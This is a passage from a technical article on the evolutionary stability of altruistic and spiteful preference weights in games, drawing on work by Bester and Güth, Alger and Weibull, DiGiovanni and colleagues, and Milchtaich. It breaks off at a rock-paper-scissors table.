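The first factor is the effect of the partner's action on the player, and the last is the effect of the player's action on the partner. In a symmetric game, these two effects have the same sign at a symmetric equilibrium, so their product is positive whether the players help or harm each other. The sign of the whole expression is therefore the sign of the middle factor, which is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

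The rule assumes, among other things, that every pair of weights has a unique equilibrium and that best responses have slopes smaller than one. It also covers only small departures from selfishness. At $k = 0.5$, it correctly predicts that a weight of 0.1 helps player 1, but it can't show that a weight of 1 hurts that player.

A negative sign means a little spite would help. In a companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel prove that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's objective, some amount of distortion benefits the player. Pure selfishness is therefore a poor objective for an agent whose opponents can see what it wants. The result is a much weaker argument for altruism, since the helpful distortion may well be spite.

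### The evolutionarily stable weight

Bester and Güth mainly ask which weights would survive if more successful players became more common. They imagine a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Each pair plays the equilibrium for its two weights, and success is measured by material payoffs.

A weight is evolutionarily stable if a population in which everyone has it can resist a few newcomers with any other weight. A newcomer paired with a member of the population must get no more than another member would. If the newcomer gets exactly as much, members must do better against newcomers than newcomers do against one another.

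For a positive $k$, the only stable weight is

$$a = \frac{k}{2-k}$$

By the balance condition above, the weight that's best for a player equals the slope of its partner's best response times $x/y$. If both players have the same weight $a$, then $x/y$ is 1, so the weight has to equal the slope, which is $k(1+a)/2$. Solving $a = k(1+a)/2$ gives the stable weight, $a = k/(2-k)$. Bester and Güth put weight $\alpha$ on a player's own payoff and $1-\alpha$ on the other's, so in their notation the stable value is $\alpha = (2-k)/2$.

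At $k = 0.5$ the stable weight is $1/3$, and each member of the population gets 0.469, compared with 0.444 in a selfish population and 0.5 in a fully altruistic one. The stable weight approaches 1 as $k$ does. At $k = 0.9$ it's about 0.82, and each member gets 1.99, compared with 0.83 in a selfish population. The most that both players could get is 2.5. So the benefits of altruism can be large when everyone has the stable weight, even though a lone altruist among selfish players gains at most a few percent.

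Bester and Güth also prove that the more altruistic player in a pair always gets less than its partner (unless $k$ is zero). This is consistent with the result above, because newcomers can spread if they get more than the rest of the population, most of whom are meeting each other, even if they get less than their partners. With $k = 0.5$, suppose a newcomer with weight $1/3$ joins a selfish population. It gets 0.446 and its partner gets 0.465. But very few selfish players ever meet the newcomer, and the others get 0.444 from one another, which is less than the newcomer gets.

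The same comparison shows why the stable population resists selfish newcomers. A selfish player paired with a member of that population gets 0.465 and its partner gets 0.446, but most members are paired with each other and get 0.469. A fully altruistic population does not resist selfish newcomers, because a newcomer there gets 0.510 while everyone else gets 0.5.

This argument requires a large population. In a group of two, a player that exploits its partner gets a higher payoff than the only other player.

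Stability also does not guarantee that a population would reach the stable weight. Heifetz and colleagues address this by ruling out weights step by step. At $k = 0.5$, whatever weight between 0 and 1 the partner has, a player's best weight is between 0.26 and 0.45. Any weight outside that range does worse than one of the range's endpoints against every possible partner. If all partners have weights in this range, the best weight is between 0.32 and 0.36, and repeating the step narrows the range further towards $1/3$. Heifetz and colleagues prove that when this process leaves a single weight, the population converges to it from any starting mix that includes every weight, as long as more successful weights spread faster.

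Bester and Güth's conclusion is weaker for payoffs that aren't quadratic. As 鵜野 explains, they show that selfishness can be stable only when actions are substitutes, and altruism only when actions are complements. They don't show that every such game has a stable weight, or that there is only one.

### Spite

For negative $k$, Bester and Güth find that selfishness is stable, partly because 0 is the lowest weight they allow. Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, and Possajennikov, in a paper from the same year, extended the model to spiteful players, who have negative weights. The formula $k/(2-k)$ then gives the stable weight for negative $k$ as well.

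With $k = -0.5$, the stable weight is −0.2. A spiteful player does more than a selfish one because it values the harm this does to its partner. The partner responds by doing less, which raises the spiteful player's payoff. Against a selfish partner, the best weight is about −0.27 and raises a player's payoff from 0.160 to 0.161. When both players are spiteful, however, neither cuts back enough for the other to benefit from spite, and at the stable weight each gets only 0.156.

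*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses the same game and points out that players at the stable altruistic weight are both better off than selfish players would be, while players at the stable spiteful weight are both worse off. In each case the weight works as a commitment that draws a favourable response from the other player, and evolution in this model favours weights that do so whether they raise or lower the players' combined payoff.

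Possajennikov's exception to the link between complements and altruism occurs when $k$ is above 2. The formula then gives a weight below −1, which is strong spite, even though the players' actions help each other. At $k = 3$, the weight is −3. Two selfish players would have no equilibrium, because each would answer an extra unit of effort with another 1.5 units and their efforts would grow without limit. With weights of −3, the best response has a slope of −3, so spite has turned complements into substitutes. There is now an equilibrium in which each player exerts 0.125 units of effort and gets a payoff of 0.156.

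That equilibrium is unstable because each player responds to a small change by the other with a change three times as large. The same instability occurs for any $k$ above 2, since the slope of each player's response at this weight is steeper than −1. The exception matters mathematically, but it's probably not a good guide to how spite would develop among agents that adjust to each other.

### One equilibrium becomes three

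Outside the range that Bester and Güth allow for $k$, altruism can also remove uniqueness. Take $k = -1.5$, so that the players interfere with each other strongly. Since an action can't be negative, a player with weight $a$ does

$$x = \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - 0.75(1+a)y\big)$$

and the other player's best response has the same form. If both players have a weight below $1/3$, the slopes are smaller than one in size and there's a single equilibrium, in which both do the same amount. At exactly $1/3$, every pair of actions adding up to 0.5 is an equilibrium. Above $1/3$ there are three equilibria.

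| Both players' weight | Actions | Material payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286, 0.286 | 0.082, 0.082 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.235, 0.235 | 0.097, 0.097 | 0.194 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the two lopsided equilibria, one player gets the entire payoff and the other chooses to do nothing. If player 1 acts at level 0.5, player 2 could gain 0.25 per unit by starting to act, but this would reduce player 1's payoff by 0.75 per unit. A selfish player 2 would act anyway. A player 2 that puts a weight of 0.5 on player 1's payoff counts that loss as 0.375, which exceeds its own gain, so it stays idle. Player 1 has no reason to act less, because its activity doesn't reduce the payoff of an idle player.

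The lopsided equilibria are stable and have the highest total that any pair of actions can achieve. Suppose the players start at the symmetric equilibrium and player 1 does slightly more. Player 2 cuts back by 1.125 times that increase, player 1 expands by 1.125 times that cut, and so on until player 2 has stopped altogether. If the players settle at a stable equilibrium, more altruism therefore raises the total from 0.163 to 0.25, but one player drops from 0.082 to 0. The weights don't determine which player that is.

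The weights do determine the outcome when only one player is altruistic. Against a selfish partner, a player with a weight above $1/3$ always ends up with nothing, and the partner gets 0.25. The selfish player can't gain if its weight then rises to 0.5 as well, because it could get 0.25 as before, 0.097 or nothing.

Heifetz and colleagues exclude games like this one from their general results because the effect of a player's weight on its payoff can differ between equilibria. Predicting which weights would spread would also require a theory of which equilibrium the players reach.

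Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, study the same kind of best response among agents who each interact only with their neighbours in a network. In their basic model, an agent's best response is $1 - \delta S$, where $S$ is the total of its neighbours' actions, or zero if that is negative. They find that a symmetric equilibrium can be unstable and coexist with stable asymmetric ones, even when the agents are identical and have equivalent positions in the network.

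Whether there can be several equilibria depends on $\delta$ and on the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which measures how much the network amplifies adjustments as they pass back and forth between agents. For two linked agents, the equilibrium is unique if $\delta$ is below 1. For four agents in a line, it is unique only if $\delta$ is below about 0.618. Above that, there are two more equilibria, in each of which one of the two middle agents does nothing.

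If neighbours in the line interact as in Bester and Güth's game, $\delta$ is $-k(1+a)/2$, so altruism raises $\delta$ when $k$ is negative. With $k = -0.8$, selfish agents have $\delta = 0.4$ and a single equilibrium, but there are three equilibria once everyone's weight $a$ exceeds about 0.55. Two agents with the same $k$ would have only one equilibrium at any weight up to 1. Limits on $k$ that guarantee uniqueness for a pair of partial altruists therefore don't guarantee it for a larger group.

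### Choosing equal concern

Dubey and Tauman (2017), in *Selfishness vs Altruism vs Balance*, argue for what they call a middle path. They compare a player that values only its own payoff, one that values only the other player's, and a "balanced" one that values both equally. The balanced player has an altruism weight of 1, so it is in the middle only because their altruist gives its own payoff no weight.

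In their first example, two players of the same type face a variety of games and are equally likely to have either role in each. Balanced players can always play an outcome with the highest total payoff. Because the roles even out over time, each gets half of that total on average, and no other way of playing gives both players more. In the game with $k = -1.5$, the players would take turns getting 0.25, so each would average 0.125, compared with 0.082 for selfish players. This helps only if the players do swap roles, since a player stuck in the idle role would still get nothing.

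The second example lets each player choose its type separately. The players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets −3 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets −1 and the cooperator gets −12. Each player programs a computer to play as one of the three types. A selfish program always defects and an altruistic one always cooperates. A balanced program does whatever the other does, because its weight of 1 lies between this game's two thresholds for cooperating, $2/9$ and $7/4$.

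Player 1's payoffs from each pair of programs, according to Dubey and Tauman, are:

| Player 1's program | Against selfish | Against altruistic | Against balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Altruistic | −12 | −3 | −3 |
| Balanced | −5 | −3 | −3 |

The balanced program never does worse than the altruistic one and does better against a selfish opponent, so there's no reason to choose the altruistic program. If neither player chooses it, the balanced program does better than the selfish one against a balanced opponent and at least as well against a selfish opponent. Both players choosing the balanced program is therefore the more robust outcome, although both choosing the selfish program is also an equilibrium.

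The argument depends on the −3 in the bottom right corner, which assumes that two balanced programs cooperate. They also have a second pure equilibrium, in which both defect and get −5. Dubey and Tauman acknowledge in their first example that balanced players can have much worse equilibria than the one they select, but in their second example they treat mutual cooperation as the only possibility. If both balanced programs defected instead, a player facing a selfish or balanced opponent would get −5 with either program, so balance would have no advantage over selfishness.

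## Weights that others cannot see, and opponents that commit to an action

The gain from a little altruism in the quadratic game disappears if the partner can't see the altruist's weight.

### Hidden weights

Take the game with $k = 0.5$ and a large selfish population, in which everyone exerts an effort of 0.667 and gets 0.444. A newcomer with altruism weight $a$ joins but looks like everyone else. Its partner expects another selfish player and does 0.667 as usual. The newcomer's blended objective then leads it to an effort of $0.667 + a/6$, which gives it a material payoff of

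$$\frac{4}{9} - \frac{a^2}{36}$$

The second term is what the newcomer loses by departing from the effort that's best for itself. The partner can't adjust its effort to a weight it doesn't know, so nothing makes up for that loss.

The table compares visible and hidden weights, for an altruist among selfish players and for a selfish player among altruists.

| Population | Newcomer | Members get | Newcomer gets if its weight is visible | Newcomer gets if its weight is hidden |
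|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Weight 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.441 |
| Weight 1/3 | Selfish | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.473 |

The evolutionarily stable weight is $1/3$ when weights are visible. When weights are hidden, a selfish newcomer does better than the existing members, because they still exert an effort of 0.75, which benefits the newcomer. Selfishness then spreads, and everyone's payoff gradually falls towards 0.444.

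The newcomer gains less from caring about its partner when the partner only sometimes sees its weight. Suppose a selfish partner sees the weight half the time and otherwise assumes the newcomer is selfish, and the newcomer doesn't know whether its weight was seen. The newcomer's best weight then falls from 0.26 to about 0.13, and its gain falls to less than a quarter of its previous size.

Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, randomly matched players each choose the action that is best by their own preferences, and evolution selects players by the material payoffs of those actions. The population's overall play must then be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, find that when players cannot see each other's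 preferences, selfish preferences resist small groups of newcomers in essentially any standard setting, and in many of these settings they take over from any starting point. Their result requires the population to split into a large number of groups for each round of play.

Neither result implies that every surviving agent is selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0, an agent with any weight below 1 still defects against defectors. Evolution cannot remove such an agent from a population of defectors, because the agent behaves exactly as they do.

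Random matching matters too. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, study hidden preferences when agents meet their own kind more often than chance would suggest. Say a rare newcomer meets another of its type with probability $\sigma$. If it does $z$ while everyone else does $x$, its average payoff is

$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(z, x) + \sigma\,\pi(z, z)$$

When agents maximise this expression, a newcomer cannot do better than they do. These agents put weight $1-\sigma$ on their own payoff and weight $\sigma$ on what they would get if everyone acted as they do, which Alger and Weibull call morality. In the quadratic game, a population of such agents acts exactly as a population with altruism weight $\sigma$ would. The benefit comes from whom these agents meet, not from any response by their partners.

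### Expectations about hidden weights

A hidden weight can't influence a partner, but what agents believe about one another's weights still can. Hashidate studies a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent knows its own weight and has only a belief about the other's. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the other agent cooperating. Cooperation is a best response when the agent's own weight is at least

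$$a(q) = \frac{(P-S) + qK}{(T-P) - qK}, \qquad K = (T-R) - (P-S)$$

This gives the threshold for cooperating with a known defector at $q = 0$ and with a known cooperator at $q = 1$. $K$ is greed minus fear. If fear is larger than greed, $K$ is negative, and an agent that expects more cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate.

Hashidate's example has $T = 2$, $R = 1$, $P = 0$ and $S = -2$, so fear is 2 and greed is 1. Everyone knows that weights are spread evenly between $1/3$ and 1. If agents expect everyone to defect, the threshold for cooperating is 1 and nobody cooperates (apart from an agent with a weight of exactly 1, which is indifferent). If they expect everyone to cooperate, the threshold is $1/3$ and everyone cooperates. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, even though the payoffs, the weights and the accurate beliefs about those weights are the same in each case.

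In this example, universal defection is a much weaker equilibrium than universal cooperation, because it survives only if agents are certain that everyone will defect. When agents expect a share $q$ to cooperate, the share that wants to cooperate is $3q/(2+q)$, which is larger than $q$ for any $q$ between 0 and 1. If agents expect 10% to cooperate, 14% want to. If they then expect 14%, 20% want to, and the share keeps climbing towards 100%.

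However, that fragility comes from the particular spread of weights. If the weights are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, both equilibria are stable. Expectations of cooperation below about 26% lead to universal defection and expectations above that lead to universal cooperation, so a population could easily get stuck in either equilibrium.

When greed exceeds fear, Hashidate finds only one symmetric equilibrium. With $T = 10$, $R = 5$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, and weights spread evenly between $1/9$ and 1, about 57% of agents cooperate in this equilibrium. They may have trouble reaching it. If everyone responds to the last cooperation rate they saw, a rate of 50% leads to 64%, which leads back to 50%.

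A higher weight still doesn't help the individual agent in any of these cases. In the cooperative equilibrium of the first example, an agent with a weight below $1/3$ would defect and get 2, while the cooperators get 1 each. Agents gain when the others expect altruism, and they gain most if they aren't altruistic themselves.

The same temptation makes it hard to reveal a weight credibly, because a player gets more from faking altruism than from having it, if the partner can be fooled. In the quadratic game with $k = 0.5$ and a selfish partner, a player known to be selfish gets 0.444, and one who really has a weight of $1/3$ gets 0.446. A selfish player whose partner believes it has that weight gets 0.450.

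### Agents that recognise each other

The stable altruism weight may not survive even when preferences are fully visible. Bester and Güth allow only preferences that add a multiple of the partner's payoff to the player's own, whereas Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allow any preferences over the outcomes of a finite two-player game. According to Alger and Weibull's *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018), the 2007 paper's main result for visible preferences is that a population can be stable only if its members get the highest payoff that two players using the same strategy can reach.

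Alger and Weibull illustrate the reason with a Prisoner's Dilemma where $T = 4$, $R = 2$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$. In a selfish population, players defect and each gets 1. Suppose a few newcomers arrive who value mutual cooperation at 7 instead of 2 but otherwise have selfish preferences. A newcomer who meets a selfish player defects, because the selfish player will defect, and both get 1. When two newcomers meet, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because each prefers 7 to the 4 from defecting. If they play it, each gets a material payoff of 2. Newcomers therefore do as well as the selfish players in most meetings and better in the rest, so their share grows.

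Biologists and economists call this a secret handshake, after a 1990 paper by Robson. The newcomers gain nothing if they play mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium between them.

No altruism weight would produce a handshake in this game. The thresholds are $1/3$ for cooperating with a defector and 1 for cooperating with a cooperator, so an agent with a weight between them cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, which is the opposite of what a handshake requires. The newcomers need a specific preference for mutual cooperation, which the blended objective can't express here.

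Partial altruists can spread in a selfish population when fear ($P - S$) exceeds greed ($T - R$). *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, by Salahshour and Couzin, simulates 10,000 agents who inherit an altruism weight from their parents, with occasional mutations. The agents start out selfish, meet in random pairs and reproduce in proportion to their material payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $T = 5$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, cooperation evolves only if $R$ is above 4, the point at which fear begins to exceed greed.

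At $R = 4.5$, for example, agents with a weight below 0.11 always defect and those above 0.25 always cooperate. Agents in between cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. No type takes over for good:

- The conditional cooperators sometimes fail to cooperate with each other, so unconditional cooperators do better and spread.
- Unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit, so defectors then spread.
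- Once defectors are common, conditional cooperators do best, because they cooperate with cooperators and still protect themselves from defectors.

Where $R$ is below 4, no weight makes an agent a conditional cooperator, and selfish agents dominate.

The model also covers the Snowdrift game, in which an agent facing a defector does better by cooperating than by also defecting. In this game, the population settles at the lowest altruism weight that makes an agent cooperate with everyone. Agents with less altruism do poorly when they confront each other, and selfish agents can exploit those with more.

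All of this assumes that every agent knows its partner's exact weight and that both play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they value it. Salahshour and Couzin consider this reasonable in small groups or where agents have reputations, and they leave incomplete information for future work. Ely and Yilankaya's theorem implies that if weights were completely hidden and matching stayed random, universal defection would be the only possible long-run outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even at $R = 4.5$.

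### Opponents that fix an action

So far every agent has responded to what it knows about its partner. An agent can instead commit to one action regardless of its partner's preferences, and this can benefit it greatly against agents that do respond.

Alger and Weibull give an example from a 1995 paper by Banerjee and Weibull. Two players can each be aggressive or peaceful. Each gets −1 if both are aggressive and 2 if both are peaceful. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Selfish players who meet each other are aggressive two thirds of the time and average 0.67. When a selfish player meets someone known to be always aggressive, the selfish player chooses to be peaceful, and the aggressive player gets 4. Always-aggressive players therefore spread until they make up $10/13$ of the population, at which point both types average only 0.15.

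In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton examine how this kind of commitment affects the stable altruism weight. They start with spite, which benefits a player only because the partner responds by lowering its own action. In the quadratic game with $k = -0.5$, a player with weight −0.2 reduces a selfish partner's payoff from 0.160 to 0.156. If the partner committed to its usual action of 0.4 instead, the spiteful player would get slightly less than the 0.160 it would get by being selfish.

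Altruists can also lose when an opponent commits to an action. At $k = 0.5$, two full altruists each exert an effort of 1 and get a payoff of 0.5. If an opponent instead commits to an effort of 0.833, the altruist responds with 0.917, and the opponent gets 0.521 while the altruist gets 0.458.

A player gains nothing by committing to an action against a population with the stable weight of $1/3$. The best effort to commit to is 0.75, which members of the population already choose, so the committed player gets the same 0.469 as they do. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a weight that is stable when all players best-respond remains an equilibrium when players can also commit to fixed actions. Their proof covers symmetric two-player games that meet a few conditions, including a unique equilibrium for every pair of weights.

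This population can no longer drive out a player that always plays 0.75, because that player gets exactly what the others get. DiGiovanni and colleagues call such a population neutrally stable, since newcomers can do as well as its members but no better. A population that always plays the selfish equilibrium action, 0.667, is also neutrally stable, because selfish best-responders can enter it and do equally well. No strategy is evolutionarily stable in the stricter sense, so the model no longer singles out altruism.

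Neutral stability is weak protection. Suppose some players in the altruistic population end up, by chance, with a fixed effort of 0.75. These players won't cut back when a partner does less, so a newcomer that does slightly less than 0.75 now beats everyone else. The altruistic population can then start to break down, even though no newcomer beat it in its original state.

### The cost of complexity

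Working out a best response to each partner takes more effort than repeating one action. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if best-responding carries any penalty, however small, the only stable strategy in a single game is to repeat the selfish equilibrium action.

The cost of best-responding breaks the tie. In the altruistic population, a player that always does 0.75 gets the same payoff from the game as everyone else but avoids this cost, so it now spreads. But 0.75 doesn't maximize a player's own payoff when others do 0.75, so players that do less can beat it. This continues until everyone does 0.667, where a best-responder would do the same thing but end up with less because of the cost.

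When players face several games, however, a player with fixed actions needs a separate one for each game or must use an action that suits some games badly. A best-responder can use the same altruism weight in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore penalize players for each distinct action or weight they use, in addition to the small penalty for best-responding. With two games, a player with two fixed actions incurs the penalty for distinct actions or weights twice, while a best-responder with one weight incurs it once.

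They test the idea in simulations with 10 players and two versions of the quadratic game. In each of 30 rounds, every player switches to the best strategy against a randomly chosen member of the population, or occasionally to a random strategy. The cost of best-responding is 0.00001. In most experiments, they set the charge per action or weight at 0.001 or 0.002, roughly the lowest level at which the population almost always ended up best-responding. The simulations therefore show that such costs can bring back altruism and spite, but not that costs in nature are that high.

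In the first experiment, half the games had almost no interaction between the players' actions ($k = 0.001$) and $k$ varied in the other half. The population became altruistic when that $k$ was positive and spiteful when it was negative, and the effect was stronger when $k$ was further from zero. But between −0.1 and 0.1, the weight stayed near zero. At −0.01, the two games were so similar that a single fixed action was good enough for both, and best-responding died out.

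The second experiment mixed games in which players help each other ($k = 0.5$) with games in which they harm each other ($k = -0.5$). An equal mix produced altruism rather than a weight of zero, probably because more is at stake in the helpful games, where two selfish players get 0.444 each, than in the harmful ones, where they get 0.160. A small weight changes a player's own payoff in proportion to these amounts, so the opposing effects should cancel when about 74% of games are harmful. In the simulations, the weight was practically zero at 70%.

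A small share of intense games can also determine whether a population becomes spiteful or altruistic. When games had either $k = -0.75$ or $k = 0.05$, the population became spiteful once about a tenth of them were the harmful kind ($k = -0.75$), and adding more of these made little difference. When games had either $k = 0.75$ or $k = -0.05$, a minority of strongly helpful games was enough to make the population altruistic.

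Whether the players benefit depends on the mix of games. With no charge per action, they generally used fixed actions, played the selfish equilibrium in each game and had close to the lowest total payoff in the experiment. A charge of 0.0015 was enough to make every population adopt a single weight. This gave the highest total when up to 70% of games were harmful, though the total barely changed at 70%. At 90%, it gave nearly the lowest total because the shared weight was then spiteful. At intermediate charges, populations often switched back and forth between selfish best-responders and players with fixed actions who took advantage of them.

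DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty over 100 times the one for best-responding may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops a general method of best-responding once, whereas it must learn and recognise the right habit for every new situation. They also suggest that reinforcement learning agents trained together might acquire altruism or spite in this way, since training often penalises complex policies, but they don't test this.

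Complexity penalties also affect the secret handshake. In the quadratic game with $k = 0.5$, an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes could play 0.667 against selfish players and 1 with its own kind. Two such agents would each get a payoff of 0.5 together, instead of the 0.444 they would get if both played 0.667. Telling the two kinds of player apart presumably carries a larger complexity penalty than best-responding. A very rare newcomer almost never meets its own kind, so it incurs this penalty for almost no gain and dies out. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for a single game and conjecture that it holds across several.

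However, this protects only against rare newcomers, and a small group that arrives together could still take over. Each meeting between two newcomers is worth an extra 0.056, so if the handshake lowers their payoff by 0.001, the gain offsets that loss once they make up about 1.8% of the population.

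## Raising everyone's weight together: Cournot competition and public goods

Milchtaich shows that if everyone in a group becomes a little more altruistic, they can all end up worse off, even in a symmetric game. This is surprising, because each agent gives something up for the others but also benefits from what the others give up. They cannot all end up worse off along a path of equilibria that pass a certain test of stability.

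### Two firms with two equilibria

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Milchtaich's example has two identical firms with no production costs. If they produce $Q$ units in total, each unit sells for

$$P(Q) = \big[(Q+0.4)\,\ln(Q+1.4)\big]^{-3/2}$$

When both firms have the same weight, close to zero, there are two equilibria, and in each the firms produce equal amounts. The table shows each firm's output and profit when both are slightly spiteful, selfish or slightly altruistic.

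| Both firms' weight | Low-output equilibrium: output | Profit | High-output equilibrium: output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.74 | 0.114 | 2.50 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.159 | 3.89 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.187 | 5.19 | 0.038 |

A weight of 0.01 raises profits by 18% at the low-output equilibrium but lowers them by 25% at the high-output equilibrium, where a little mutual spite would raise them.

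The reason is the slope of the reaction curve, which plots a firm's best output against the other firm's output. Altruism lowers the whole curve, because each firm gives some weight to the harm its output does to the other's profit. With this unusual demand, the curve slopes upwards, so each firm produces more when the other does.

At the low-output equilibrium the slope is about 0.91. A weight of 0.01 first makes each firm cut its output by about 0.02. Each firm then responds to the other's cut with a further cut about 0.91 times as large, and so on, for a total of roughly 0.2.

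At the high-output equilibrium the slope is about 1.06, so each firm answers a cut in the other's output with a slightly larger cut, and the cuts do not converge. The new equilibrium is at higher output. Altruism lowers each firm's best response at the old equilibrium by about 0.08 units. If both firms produce one more unit, the best response rises by 1.06 units, 0.06 more than output, which closes only part of that gap. Both firms therefore have to produce about 1.3 units more before their outputs are best responses again.

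This loss of profit is less worrying than it looks, because firms are unlikely to stay at the high-output equilibrium. For selfish firms, that equilibrium is 3.89 units each. If both produce slightly more, each wants to increase its output further, and output grows without limit. If both produce slightly less, they cut back until they reach 1.25. Altruism raises the output above which this unlimited growth begins. Two firms that start at 4.5 units each would expand forever if they were selfish, but with weights of 0.01 they would cut back to 1.06 and earn 0.187 each.

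### Static stability

*Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2020) compares a stable equilibrium to a ball at the bottom of a pit, which gravity pulls back if something displaces it. A ball at the top of a hill is also in equilibrium, but any displacement sends it further away. In a game, the players' incentives correspond to gravity. This stability is called static because it depends only on those incentives, not on how quickly or in what order players act on them.

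Suppose that everyone uses a strategy $y$ and that the players then switch, one at a time, to a nearby strategy $x$. Add up what each player gains or loses from its own switch. The strategy $y$ is stable if this sum is negative for every nearby $x$, and definitely unstable if it is positive for every nearby $x$. For two players, let $u(x, y)$ be the blended objective of a player who uses $x$ while the other uses $y$. Stability then requires

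$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,u(x,y) - u(y,y) + u(x,x) - u(y,x)\,\big] < 0$$

The first two terms give the gain of the player who switches first, and the last two give the gain of the player who switches second. The factor of one half does not affect the sign. A Nash equilibrium only requires that the first player gains nothing. Some equilibria are neither stable nor definitely unstable, because only some nearby switches produce a gain.

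When strategies are numbers, such as outputs, a symmetric equilibrium is stable if the slope of the reaction curve is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

A slope below −1 also passes the test for static stability, so passing doesn't guarantee that players who adjust to each other will stay at an equilibrium. For example, the symmetric equilibrium in the quadratic game with $k = -1.5$ and weights of 0.5 passes, but players who respond to each other in turn would leave it for one of the lopsided equilibria. Whether learning algorithms reach stable equilibria is a separate question.

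### The theorem and why it holds

Take a symmetric game with any number of players, who all have the same altruism weight. Let that weight rise gradually to a value no higher than 1, and follow one equilibrium as it does. The equilibrium strategy must change continuously and may return to the same value only finitely many times. The payoff must also change smoothly enough, for which a continuous derivative is sufficient. Milchtaich proves that:

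- if the strategy is stable at every weight along the way, each player's material payoff rises
- if it is definitely unstable at every weight along the way, each player's material payoff falls.

It isn't obvious why stability should matter here, since it compares strategies at a single weight and the theorem compares different weights. The proof connects the two with an identity. Take two weights $a < b$ with strategies $x_a$ and $x_b$, and let $\pi(x)$ be each player's material payoff when both use $x$. Let $I_a$ be the players' overall incentive, at weight $a$, to switch from $x_a$ to $x_b$, as measured by the expression in the stability test. Let $I_b$ be their overall incentive to switch back at weight $b$. For two players,

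$$(b-a)\big[\pi(x_b) - \pi(x_a)\big] = -(1-b)\,I_a - (1-a)\,I_b$$

If both strategies are stable, both incentives are negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the payoff is higher at the higher weight. If both strategies are definitely unstable, every sign reverses, so the payoff is lower at the higher weight.

The identity holds because the overall incentive to switch has two parts. One is the change in payoff that each player gets if both switch. The other is the difference between what a player using the new strategy gets against the old one and what its opponent gets. At weight $a$ the overall incentive is

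$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+a)\times\text{common change} + (1-a)\times\text{difference between players}\big]$$

At a higher weight, the common change counts for more relative to the difference. If players don't want to leave $x_a$ at the lower weight and don't want to return to it at the higher one, then $x_b$ must give them a higher common payoff.

Since stability covers only nearby strategies, this argument works only for small steps. The rest of the proof shows that such steps exist at almost every weight and add up to a rise over the whole path.

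For two players who choose numbers, Milchtaich also gives the rate at which the payoff changes. In Bester and Güth's quadratic game with $m = 1$, this rate works out at

$$\frac{d\pi}{da} = \frac{(1-a)\,k^2}{(2-k(1+a))^3}$$

The rate is positive when $k$ is between −1 and 1 (other than 0) and the weights are below 1. Because $k$ is squared in the numerator, raising everyone's weight together helps whether the players' actions are complements or substitutes, whereas raising one player's weight while the partner stays selfish helps only when the actions are complements.

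### Contributions to a public good

The same reversal can occur in a large population. In another of Milchtaich's examples, each player has one unit of a private good and contributes some part $x$ of it to a public good. If the average contribution is $y$, the population produces $\varphi(y)$ of the public good, and each player gets $\varphi(y) - x$. The slope $\varphi'$ is always above 1, so everyone would benefit if everyone contributed more.

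A single player in an infinite population can't change the average. Milchtaich therefore assumes that altruists consider the marginal effect of contributions like their own, as if each unit they gave added $\varphi'(y)$ to the public good. A player who puts weight $r$ on this effect and $1-r$ on its own payoff will contribute if $r\varphi'(y)$ exceeds $1-r$. In an equilibrium where players contribute some of their endowment but not all of it, the two must be equal:

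$$\varphi'(y) = \frac{1-r}{r}$$

When $r$ rises, the right-hand side falls, so the equilibrium moves to a point where the production function is less steep. If the function is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before, this point is at a higher contribution. If it's convex, so that each extra unit adds more, the point is at a lower one. These two functions show the difference:

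| Production function | Slope | Average contribution at r = 0.25 | At r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave: 4y − y² | 4 − 2y | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Convex: 2y + y² | 2 + 2y | 0.50 | 0.17 |

With the convex function, the equilibrium in the table is another tipping point. There are two other equilibria, one where everyone contributes nothing and one where everyone contributes everything. If the average contribution rises above the tipping point, contributing becomes worthwhile for everyone, and they all end up contributing everything. The tipping point is one half at $r = 0.25$ but only one sixth at $r = 0.3$. Altruism therefore lowers contributions at the unstable equilibrium, which makes the best outcome much easier to reach.

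This pattern also appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0. Raising both weights from $1/2$ to $3/4$ lowers each agent's average payoff in the mixed equilibrium from 2.44 to 2.08, even though it makes mutual cooperation easier to reach.

### Harm when there is only one equilibrium

Altruism can also lower payoffs in games with a single equilibrium, where play cannot move to a better one. Milchtaich's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some wins are worth more than others. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

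| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
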